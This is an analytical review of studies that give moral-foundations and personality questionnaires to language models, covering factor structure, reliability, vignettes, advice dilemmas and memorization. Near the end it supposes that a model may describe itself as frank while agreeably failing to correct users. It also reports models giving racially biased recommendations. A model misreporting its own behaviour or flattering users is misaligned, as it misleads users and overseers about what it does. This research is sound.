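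A better check is to compare correlations within and between foundations. If the foundations are separate dimensions, two care items should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with an authority item. In the example, any two items correlate at .5, whether or not they come from the same foundation.

### Hundreds of runs of one model

Peereboom and colleagues used two personality questionnaires to compare three OpenAI models with 365 people in the United Kingdom. The 60-item HEXACO measures six traits, including honesty-humility and emotionality, and a 42-item test measures dark traits such as psychopathy and sadistic cruelty. They ran each model 401 times, each time with all the items in one prompt and a temperature drawn at random between 0 and 1. They got 399 valid runs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 387 from GPT-4 and 401 from GPT-4 Turbo.

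Peereboom and colleagues began with confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor and measures how well that structure reproduces the observed correlations. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. Researchers usually look for at least .95. The human answers to the HEXACO reached only .75. For the models, the analysis failed. It produced impossible correlations above 1 between the factors for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution for GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, so they could not analyse its answers.

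The researchers then used exploratory factor analysis, which groups items by their correlations without a prior hypothesis. In the human answers, the factors largely matched the intended traits. In both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items from different traits. A varying tendency to agree is a likely reason, because it shifts all reverse-scored items in the same direction once their scores are converted. The researchers still found no sensible structure when they repeated the analysis at ten fixed temperatures, so random temperatures were not the cause. The two models' answers on the dark traits shared too little variance for any factor analysis.

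A researcher who looked only at the total scores could have missed all this. In people, honesty-humility correlates negatively with the four dark traits, from −.33 to −.57. GPT-4's correlations were weaker but also negative, from −.22 to −.24, which a researcher could have reported as evidence of validity. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were all positive, at .40 or .41. Such uniform values fit a single response habit better than four distinct traits. GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which would be alarming if the scale measured cruelty in the model.

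Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires do not validly measure the human traits in these models and that the traits may not exist there. The evidence for the second claim is weak. A model with a perfectly stable personality would vary only by chance from run to run, so a factor analysis of its runs would have no personality differences to find. They anticipate this objection and reply that the correlations between traits should then still match the human ones. But correlations found across people need not hold within one individual. For example, fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones, even though each typist makes more mistakes when typing faster.

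This result rules out using several hundred completed questionnaires from one model as a substitute for responses from several hundred people, even if the average scores look convincing.

### One model with many personas

Sühr and colleagues found that, without personas, most of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers did not vary, even at a temperature of 1. To get variation, they gave these two models and Llama 2 a hundred short descriptions of fictional people, for example a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga daily. The models answered the BFI-2, a 60-item test of the Big Five traits, as each of these people.

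In human data, the items of the BFI-2 form five blocks, one per trait. None of the three models reproduced this pattern, whether they received the items separately or in a single conversation. The table shows the results for the single conversation, with alpha and the one-factor fit averaged over the five traits. The last human value comes from another Big Five questionnaire.

| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one factor for each trait alone | CFI, five factors together |
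|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .94 | .49 | .32 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .74 | .36 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .78 | .58 |
| People | .87 | .79 | .71 |

Llama 2 had the highest alpha and the worst fit. Its answers were highly consistent, but not in the way the theory behind the test requires. Sühr and colleagues warn that alpha does not meaningfully measure reliability when the factor model fails.

Human fit also falls well short of .95, which complicates the comparison. On single traits, GPT-4's fit was nearly as good as people's. But when Sühr and colleagues divided each trait into its three intended facets, human fit rose to .90 and GPT-4's fell to .55. When they added a factor for the tendency to agree, human fit met or came close to the usual standards, but the analysis reached no solution for any of the models. GPT-4 seems to have reproduced some of the broad consistency within traits but not their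 finer structure.

The test procedure can easily create structure in a model's answers. In another condition, Sühr and colleagues removed the personas, fixed only the answer to the first item and let the models answer the rest. Llama 2's answers formed two clear components, which cannot reflect differences between characters because there were no characters. The components presumably arose because the fixed first answer influenced the later ones.

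The main contrary result is in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), by Serapio-García and colleagues. They gave a 300-item Big Five test to Google's PaLM models under many personas and reported high reliability, as well as correlations between total scores that they took as evidence of validity. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may arise because PaLM was better at simulating a varied population, or because the longer test raised the reliability.

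The effect of length is easy to calculate. For k items with an average correlation of r, alpha is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If the average correlation between items is .10, alpha is .40 for the 6 items of an MFQ foundation, .57 for the 12 items of a BFI-2 trait and .87 for the 60 items per trait in a 300-item test. The longer test can therefore have a high alpha even when its items are only weakly correlated. Correlations between total scores are not conclusive either, as Peereboom and colleagues' results for GPT-4 illustrate. The favourable findings for PaLM may be correct, but they concern personality when the model is assigned characters and cannot establish that the five moral foundations exist in any model.

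Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested the same kind of structure in the 37 much newer models that they had asked to answer as Lithuanian employees. To compare the factors in the models' answers with those in the employees' answers, they used Tucker's coefficient of congruence,

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the loadings of item i in the two groups. A value of 1 means that the loadings are proportional.

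High congruence (φ) can occur by chance. If three items have loadings of .8, .7 and .6 in people and .6, .8 and .7 in a model, the model ranks the items in the wrong order, but φ is still 1.46 / 1.49 = .98 because all the loadings are positive and similar in size. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the item labels 500 times and checked whether the real congruence was higher than the shuffled values.

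| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | .83 | .37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | .86 | .76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | .77 | .73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | .80 | .71 | 20 of 37 |

The other seven models gave no usable factor solution for work performance, so every model that could be tested on it passed. Modern models can therefore reproduce a human factor structure when they play varied people. But the average congruence was highest for work engagement, where ten models were no better than chance. A congruence of .85 in a study of the MFQ would therefore be weak evidence of a human factor structure if the study didn't compare it with chance.

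The subscales were also too similar in the models' answers. A common rule treats two subscales as distinct only if the average correlation between their items, relative to the correlations within each subscale, is below .85. On average, 67 per cent of the subscale pairs in the models' answers broke this rule, compared with 33 per cent in the employees' answers. A general factor also explained more of the common variance in the models' answers than in people's, as if the models' answers to many different questions all fell on a single scale from bad to good.

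Human answers to the MFQ would also do badly under the same rule. The ratio is in effect the corrected correlation, which in the Norwegian data exceeds .85 for all four pairs of foundations within the individualizing and binding groups. The useful test for a model is whether the six pairs with one foundation from each group correlate as weakly as they do in people, at .56 or less.

Even a perfect match to human answers under personas would not show that a model has the traits being measured. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also generated answers with a Gaussian copula, a statistical procedure that copies the distributions and correlations in a set of data. They fitted it to the answers of 163 employees and compared its output with the full human sample. Its overall similarity score was .82, against .81 for the best language model. A copula has no attitude to work, so reproducing the human correlations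 does not require having the traits. A language model that passed such a test on the MFQ would have shown that it has learned which moral opinions go together in people.

### Fifty models as respondents

Plisiecki and colleagues treated each model as one respondent, which comes closest to the way psychologists study people. For the MFQ-30 under the neutral prompt, they kept the 34 models that had answered every item and analysed all 32 items, including the two catch items. Parallel analysis retained two factors. This method keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.

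The first factor accounted for 23.5 per cent of the variance of the items, and its loadings made up about 71 per cent of the combined strength of both. The second therefore accounted for roughly 10 per cent. About two thirds of the differences between the models' ratings belonged to neither factor. (The percentages do not add up exactly, because the method allows the factors to correlate.)

Two factors would be expected if models differed in how much weight they give to individualizing and binding concerns. Other explanations also predict two factors, and only the loadings of the individual items can distinguish between the explanations.

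| Explanation | Expected pattern of loadings |
|---|---|
| Individualizing and binding concerns | The 12 care and fairness items load on one factor and the 18 other scored items on the second |
| The two answer formats | The relevance items load on one factor and the agreement items on the second |
| A general tendency to give high ratings | Nearly all items load positively on the first factor, including the one about skill at maths |
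| Socially desirable answering | Items that almost everyone approves of load on one factor, whatever their foundation |

The number of factors is also uncertain. With 34 respondents and 32 items, chance alone produces strong patterns. If the items were unrelated and the sample very large, every dimension would have the variance of one item, but in random data of this size the largest can easily have the variance of about four. Parallel analysis therefore keeps only large factors and can miss weak but real ones. A sample of 34 Norwegians would probably not separate care from fairness either, because the two are so closely related in the full sample. The result is compatible with the human pattern and with several others, so it does not show that models lack foundations that people have.

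Each model also answered each item only once, at a temperature of 1. Three items in two anxiety questionnaires appeared twice in identical form, which let Plisiecki and colleagues estimate how much this matters. The models repeated their answer 70.5 per cent of the time, and the two sets of answers correlated at .55. If MFQ items are equally unreliable, two items with a true correlation of .60 would appear to correlate at only .60 × .55 = .33. Plisiecki and colleagues chose this setting deliberately and argue that it makes their results conservative, since random noise hides shared structure and does not create it. That is a good defence of the factors they found, but the noise could also have hidden others.

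For their main result, they gave each model one score on each of the 45 questionnaires, a weighted sum of its answers based on the first factor, and looked for dimensions that the questionnaires had in common. The first component explained 47.1 per cent of the variance, the second 12.0 and the third 6.8. In a table of random numbers for 50 models and 45 questionnaires, the first component would explain about 8 per cent, so chance cannot explain this result. When they changed the prompt to the functional-analog framing, the first component still explained 41.3 per cent.

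To help interpret the component, three psychology students rated items on properties such as social desirability and how much they concerned inner life, without seeing the models' answers. Among the 289 items that could be matched, those about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, and socially desirable ones negatively. Desirability was the stronger predictor (standardized coefficient −.41, compared with .23 for inner life). All six rated properties together explained only 22.1 per cent of the differences between items.

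Differences in training between companies do not explain the component either, since models from the same company scored very differently on it. Scores across the 50 models ranged from −10.3, for GPT-5.4 Pro, to 8.1. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5.

Two models' MFQ scores may therefore differ because of a habit that also shapes their answers about mindfulness and empathy. It is not known how strongly this habit affects MFQ scores. The component's correlations with 32 of the 45 questionnaires were above .50 in absolute value, but the strongest examples that Plisiecki and colleagues name concern subjects such as empathy, mindfulness and emotional control, and do not include the MFQ-30. The habit may affect the MFQ-2 more, because many of its items describe feelings. A researcher could check by giving models both the MFQ and a questionnaire on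 inner experience, then testing whether their foundation scores still differ after controlling for the habit.

### What a confirmatory test would need

A confirmatory test would specify the foundations in advance and compare a five-factor structure with two-factor and one-factor structures. With 30 scored items, the five-factor structure requires estimating 70 numbers: 30 loadings, 30 error variances and 10 correlations between factors. Plisiecki and colleagues' 34 language models with complete data are far too few for this test.

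More models exist, but they are not independent. In *Position*, Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built on a small number of pre-trained ones. If a sample consists of families with m models each, and two models from the same family correlate at ρ, the sample is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. For 400 models in families of 20 with a correlation of .5, that is 400 / 10.5, or about 38. Testing ten further variants of Llama adds much less information than testing ten models with separate origins.

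Researchers can reduce the noise more easily than they can add models. They can average each item over many runs and prompts, which removes most of the sampling error that weakened the correlations in the study of 50 models. They can still ask each item in a separate conversation, because a lasting difference between two models affects all the relevant items either way. New reversed and irrelevant items would help separate a tendency to agree from a general concern for morality.

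Using personas is an easier alternative, and the answers that Costa and colleagues collected from 100 personas per model would already be suitable for a factor analysis. The analysis would show whether personas that score high on care also score high on fairness, and likewise for loyalty and authority, though not whether these concerns guide the model's answers when it has no persona.

Either kind of test needs a human comparison of the same size. A researcher could draw 1,000 random groups of 34 people from the Norwegian sample and analyse each in the same way as the 34 models. If most groups also gave two factors, finding two factors in the models' answers would not show that models differ from people. If the analysis usually separated the individualizing items from the binding items in the human groups but not in the models, a model's binding score would have no clear meaning, even if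 the model repeated it reliably.

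## Whether the scores agree with moral judgments and behaviour

A foundation score could be useful for predicting behaviour even if its six items do not form a separate factor in models' answers. If models with high authority scores more often advise employees to obey their managers, a company choosing a model to advise its staff could use the score as a warning, even if the items measure a general readiness to agree rather than concern for authority.

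Models could answer the MFQ with a perfect human factor structure and still give advice unrelated to their scores. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether the scores predict what the models do outside the questionnaire.

### The questionnaire and the vignettes

Nunes and colleagues compared the MFQ with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, 68 short descriptions of specific wrongs. In one, a student copies a classmate's answers in a final exam, and in another, a runner takes a shortcut to win a marathon. The respondent rates each act from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong). The vignettes fall into seven groups because they cover liberty as well as the five foundations, and they separate emotional harm from physical harm.

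GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered both instruments in one conversation, in either order, with the items shuffled. The analysis used 189 conversations for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude. (The text of the paper implies 182 for GPT-4, a difference too small to matter.) For each group of vignettes, the researchers fitted the regression

V = β₀ + β₁·care + β₂·fairness + β₃·loyalty + β₄·authority + β₅·purity + ε,

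where V is the average wrongness rating and the five predictors are the MFQ scores from the same conversation. R² is the share of the variation in V that the five scores account for. The human R² values come from the study by Clifford and colleagues that introduced the vignettes in 2015.

| Respondents | Average alpha, MFQ | Average alpha, vignettes | R² across groups of vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
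| GPT-4 | .81 | .72 | .01 to .06 |
| Claude 2.1 | .46 | .91 | .04 to .10 |
| People | .74 | .87 | .17 to .38 |

In people, the matching MFQ score was always a significant predictor of moral judgments. For example, people who scored high on loyalty judged disloyal acts more severely. The models showed almost no such relationship. GPT-4's average R² was .04, and five predictors of pure noise would produce an average of about 5/188 = .03. Two of its 35 coefficients were significant at the 5 per cent level, about as many as chance would produce, although one of them linked loyalty scores to loyalty vignettes.

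Claude's purity score predicted its ratings of all seven groups of vignettes, including those about fairness and physical harm. A link this broad looks more like a general tendency to give high or low ratings in a particular conversation than like the specific link to purity violations that would support the questionnaire.

Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models answer each instrument about as consistently as people do but fail to apply their stated values to specific cases. Jung and colleagues describe the same study as having found reasonable validity and low reliability, which is nearly the opposite. The only figure that fits their description is Claude's alpha of .46 on the MFQ, and even that is weak evidence of unreliability. When the MFQ came first, Claude gave exactly the same 30 ratings in all 99 valid conversations. But alpha cannot be calculated without variation, and all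 of the variation within either order came from the other 59 conversations, where the MFQ came second.

### Hypocrisy or two different instruments

Nunes and colleagues call a model hypocritical if it endorses a value in the abstract but contradicts it in a specific case. They acknowledge that philosophers often tie hypocrisy to pretence or a lack of moral seriousness, but reply that a model's written statements are all we can examine. Their definition is workable, but the regressions do not test for hypocrisy in this sense.

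Two models could both give every fairness item a 5 in every conversation, while one always rates cheating in an exam as not at all wrong and the other always rates it as extremely wrong. The first model is hypocritical by this definition and the second is perfectly coherent, but a regression across conversations cannot distinguish them because neither model's answers vary.

Small random variations do not solve the problem. Let v be the weight that a model gives to a foundation. Its MFQ score in one conversation is M = v + e, and its vignette rating is V = a + bv + u, where e and u are random errors. Across people, v differs, and a positive b makes M and V rise together. Across conversations with one model, v stays the same, so

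Cov(M, V) = Cov(e, u).

If the errors are independent, the covariance is zero no matter how strongly the model's values shape its judgments. The human R² of .17 to .38 comes from differences between people, and repeated runs of a single model have no equivalent.

In this experiment, the model could see its answers to the first instrument while completing the second, so the errors in the two were not necessarily independent. A model that happened to rate loyalty unusually high could have judged betrayal more harshly to stay consistent. The low R² values show that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rarely did this. These values reflect consistency within a single conversation and do not show whether models with higher average loyalty scores judge betrayal more severely. To test that, a researcher would give both instruments to many models, average each model's answers over several runs and prompts, and correlate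 the averages across models.

Even then, we should not expect the two instruments to agree perfectly. An R² between .17 and .38 corresponds to a correlation between .41 and .62, and measurement error alone would limit the human correlation to roughly √(.74 × .87) = .80. People who give purity little weight in the abstract may still condemn a disgusting act because it also harms someone. Respondents also rate what is relevant to a judgment in half of the MFQ, but how wrong an act is in the vignettes.

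Political psychologists have raised a similar doubt about people. Blumenau and Lauderdale, in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, argue that liberals and conservatives can rate abstract principles differently without having fundamentally different moral intuitions. They asked survey respondents in Britain and the United States to compare moral violations, inferred the importance of each foundation from the answers, and found that the two political groups were much alike. This suggests that ratings of principles and comparisons of cases capture partly different things, rather than that people are hypocritical, and the same may be true of language models.

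Nunes and colleagues are right that models can substitute for human participants in moral psychology only if they reproduce the link between people's moral principles and their judgments of specific cases. A model that lacks this link is unsuitable, whatever the reason. Repeated runs of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 did not reproduce the link. Both models are obsolete, so the result is now mainly useful as a lesson in study design.

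### Agreement with other questionnaires

Jung and colleagues treated each model as one respondent, which avoids the problem with repeated runs. The same 17 models whose answers often changed when the options were reversed also took tests of racism and sexism. The two parts of the sexism test measure hostile sexism, which portrays women as trying to control men, and benevolent sexism, which portrays them as pure and in need of men's protection. The researchers expected three correlations based on theory and human studies, and found all three in the expected direction.

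| Pair of scores | Expected | Rank correlation across models | Earlier version of the study, 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racism and sexism | Moderate positive | .47 | .53 |
| Authority and benevolent sexism | Weak to moderate positive | .43 | .43 |
| Fairness and hostile sexism | Weak negative | −.37 | −.28 |

These are Spearman rank correlations, so they depend only on the order of the models. With 17 models they are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval around .43 runs from about −.06 to .76, and it should be wider because many of the models belong to the same families.

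The link between authority and benevolent sexism also comes partly from overlap between the tests' items. One of the six authority items in the MFQ is the statement that men and women have different roles in society. A model that gives this item a high rating will probably also give high ratings to some of the statements about men protecting women. Recalculating the correlation without that item would show how much of the .43 depends on it.

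A tendency to agree could also have contributed. The benevolent sexism scale has eight regular items and three reversed ones, so a model that overrates every item by an amount *a* raises its average by (8*a* − 3*a*)/11, or nearly half of *a*, while its average authority rating rises by the full *a*. But the hostile sexism scale has the same mix of items, so this tendency would have raised both the fairness and hostile sexism scores. They moved in opposite directions, so agreement bias cannot explain all three results.

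Socially desirable answering can produce a correlation between endorsing fairness and rejecting racist and sexist statements. A model that has learned which opinions are acceptable will do both, and a model that has learned this less thoroughly will do less of each. Such correlations show that models answer related questionnaires in related ways, as convergent validity requires, but the evidence still consists entirely of ratings of statements.

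### From scores to advice

To test behaviour, Jung and colleagues asked the models for advice on everyday dilemmas. In one, Julia's boss has deliberately left her colleagues out of an event, and Julia has to decide whether to tell them. Advice to keep quiet counts in favour of authority. A model's advice score for a foundation is the share of dilemmas in which it recommended the action that affirms the foundation or advised against the action that violates it.

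The dilemmas about care, fairness and loyalty came from an existing collection, *DailyDilemmas*. It had too few about authority and purity, so the researchers searched Reddit advice forums for posts similar in meaning to the MFQ's authority and purity items, and GPT-4o rewrote the posts as short dilemmas. One researcher then removed unsuitable cases. GPT-4o also judged whether the models' advice supported a given action, answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

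Jung and colleagues found only negative or weakly positive correlations between test scores and behaviour across 16 models. The models with the highest authority scores on the MFQ were not the ones that deferred to authority most often in their advice. The researchers conclude that the test scores do not reflect what the models do. They left out Centaur, a model trained on data from psychological experiments, because it did not follow the task instructions.

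This is the most direct evidence against treating MFQ scores as predictions, but it rules out a strong relationship more convincingly than a modest one. With 16 models, an observed correlation of .20 is compatible with true values from about −.33 to .63, a range that includes the human correlations between the MFQ and the vignettes (.41 to .62).

The models also differed little in their advice. The table uses the scores of 12 models from the earlier version of the study. The last column converts the gap between the highest and lowest scores into a number of dilemmas.

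| Foundation | Dilemmas | Lowest advice score | Highest advice score | Gap in dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 37 | .44 | .64 | 7 |
| Fairness | 43 | .59 | .71 | 5 |
| Loyalty | 43 | .32 | .45 | 6 |
| Authority | 60 | .23 | .34 | 7 |
| Purity | 44 | .39 | .57 | 8 |

The models at the two extremes differed by the equivalent of five to eight dilemmas per foundation, and most models were much closer together. GPT-4o's verdicts matched the researchers' labels 88 per cent of the time. An error rate of 12 per cent means about seven wrong verdicts on the 60 authority dilemmas, which is as large as the gap between the most and least deferential models. Some of these errors will cancel out and others will affect every model alike, but the rest make the ranking of such closely spaced models less reliable.

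Ambiguous advice lowers a model's score because it counts as support for neither side. A model that lays out both options and leaves the decision to the user therefore scores low on all five foundations, and its rank reflects its caution more than how it weighs moral concerns.

Some of the scoring is debatable too. In one loyalty dilemma, an employee wonders whether to report an underperforming colleague, and keeping silent counts against loyalty. That makes sense if the employee owes loyalty to the company, but it is backwards if the employee owes it to the colleague. In a purity dilemma, telling a friend that she smells counts in favour of purity, so a blunt model would score higher on purity than a tactful one. If a model's advice and questionnaire answers disagree on cases like these, the advice score may be wrong.

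A low correlation across models between MFQ scores and advice in the dilemmas could come from the models, the questionnaire or the dilemmas. Researchers could help narrow down the cause by having several hundred people take the MFQ and then advise the characters in the same dilemmas. This would show whether the questionnaire predicts even human advice in this task.

In the other two tests, models that scored better on the questionnaire tended to behave worse. The models that looked least sexist on the questionnaire wrote the most gender-stereotyped reference letters. Those that looked least racist tended to recommend poorer neighbourhoods to Black users than to white users, and within model families the larger models did this more. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women or Black people triggers a trained response that a request for a letter does not.

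Differences in ability between models may also contribute. In the earlier version of the study, the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, treated Black and white users almost identically, but it also seemed to answer the racism items purely by the position of the options. A model whose output depends little on the content of its prompt cannot discriminate by race or reject a racist statement. In a sample that runs from 1 billion to more than a hundred billion parameters, such differences can create or hide a correlation between test scores and behaviour. Comparing only models that pass checks like the catch items would reduce the problem but make the sample even smaller.

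### Memorized items

The mismatch may arise because models recognize the questionnaire. Nunes and colleagues suggest that their two models had learned which answers go with the MFQ and which go with the vignettes without mastering the concepts that connect the two. They attribute this to each set of texts appearing together in the training data.

Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) studied tests of personality and values in *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires*, also titled *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They compared established questionnaires, such as the Big Five Inventory, with "ecologically valid" questions, which resemble the situations in which people use a model. The established questionnaires gave a misleading picture of the models' behaviour, and the researchers suggest that models respond to the familiar wording. Resembling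 real use is neither necessary nor sufficient for a question to predict what a model does.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, because realistic questions also differ from questionnaire items in length, detail and subject. "Memorized" can also mean several things. A model may have memorized the text of an item, but the text does not contain a rating. It may have learned typical ratings from published averages or completed questionnaires. Or it may never have seen the item but recognize the style of a psychological test, as GPT-4 seems to have done with the Big Five.

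Jung and colleagues treat their reworded items as a control for contamination, since the new sentences cannot have been in the training data. The models kept 63 per cent of their MFQ answers, so most of the ratings did not depend on the exact wording. But a statement that sexual purity is a precious virtue is still recognizable as a test item, so the control cannot rule out a learned response to the style of such items.

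A more informative test would use the same data to check whether the models' scores on the reworded MFQ predict their advice on the dilemmas better than their scores on the original do. If memory of the original wording causes the mismatch, the reworded scores should predict the advice better. If both sets of scores predict it equally badly, the cause is something else, such as the style of the items, the rating format or the dilemmas.

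Researchers could also test directly whether a model has memorized the items by giving it the first half of each one and checking whether it completes the sentence word for word. Its ratings of the items it can complete should then be worse predictors than its ratings of the others. To test whether the model recognizes the questionnaire's style, they could put the content of an item in an ordinary request. For example, the model would answer a parent who asks whether to insist on respect for authority, instead of rating the statement that all children need to learn it.

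The strongest test of whether memorization causes a gap between scores and advice would be to train two copies of an open model on the same text, except that one copy also sees the MFQ, its scoring key and published results. If only that copy showed the gap, memorization would be the cause. None of the studies described here did this, so memorization is a plausible explanation that has no direct evidence for the MFQ.

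### Prompts that change scores and donations

The main evidence that the scores do agree with behaviour is a donation experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues. They looked for prompts that pushed GPT-3's MFQ profile towards particular foundations, then asked the model to donate to charity in a simulated conversation. The prompts that changed the foundation scores also changed how much the model offered to give.

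The experiment shows that the questionnaire can measure something relevant to behaviour. If memory or a habit of repeating one digit had fixed the ratings, the prompts could not have changed them. But the experiment varied the prompt within one model, while claims about MFQ scores usually concern differences between models without such prompts. A prompt that tells a model to care about suffering can raise its care ratings and its donations separately, even if the two are unrelated without the prompt.

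An invented example with two models illustrates the difference.

| Model | Care score without a prompt | Donation without a prompt | Care score with a caring prompt | Donation with a caring prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | $40 | 26 | $60 |
| B | 25 | $20 | 29 | $45 |

In both models, the prompt raises the care score and the donation, so testing either model alone would show a perfect match between score and donation. But model B has the higher care score in each condition and donates less in each. A buyer who used the default care scores to choose the more generous model would wrongly choose model B.

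The prompts may also have made it easier for scores to match behaviour than it would be in practice. The MFQ's care items and a charity's appeal both concern people who suffer, so a single instruction about compassion clearly applies to both. It would be harder to predict whether a prompt that raises purity scores also makes a model more willing to help with a genetics project, for example.

The result does support a narrower use of the questionnaire. A developer who has written a system prompt to make a model more deferential could give the model the MFQ before and after adding the prompt, as a quick sign that it has had an effect, and then check the behaviour itself. To support the broader use, researchers would need to correlate the default scores of many models with their default donations, and do the same for tasks where the request doesn't mention the relevant foundation.

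### A questionnaire written for models

Many explanations for the mismatch are based on the MFQ having been written for humans. Its items refer to countries, families and feelings, a higher rating on any item raises the score, and the items have been public for years. If these were the only problems, a questionnaire written for language models should predict their behaviour much better.

Contreras's 2026 instrument uses new items, most of which describe observable chatbot behaviour, and includes many reversed statements. Contreras still found a gap between the 25 models' self-reports and their behaviour.

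His questionnaire does not measure the five moral foundations, so we can't assume the MFQ would show a gap of the same size. But the gap is a reason to doubt that better items alone would make self-reports accurate. Suppose an item states that the model points out mistakes in a user's argument. To answer correctly, the model has to predict what it would do in other conversations. Its training may have rewarded it for sounding frank when asked about itself, and separately for being agreeable when a user presents a weak argument. Unless something in training links the model's self-description to its behaviour, it can rate the item 5 every time and still fail to point out the mistakes.
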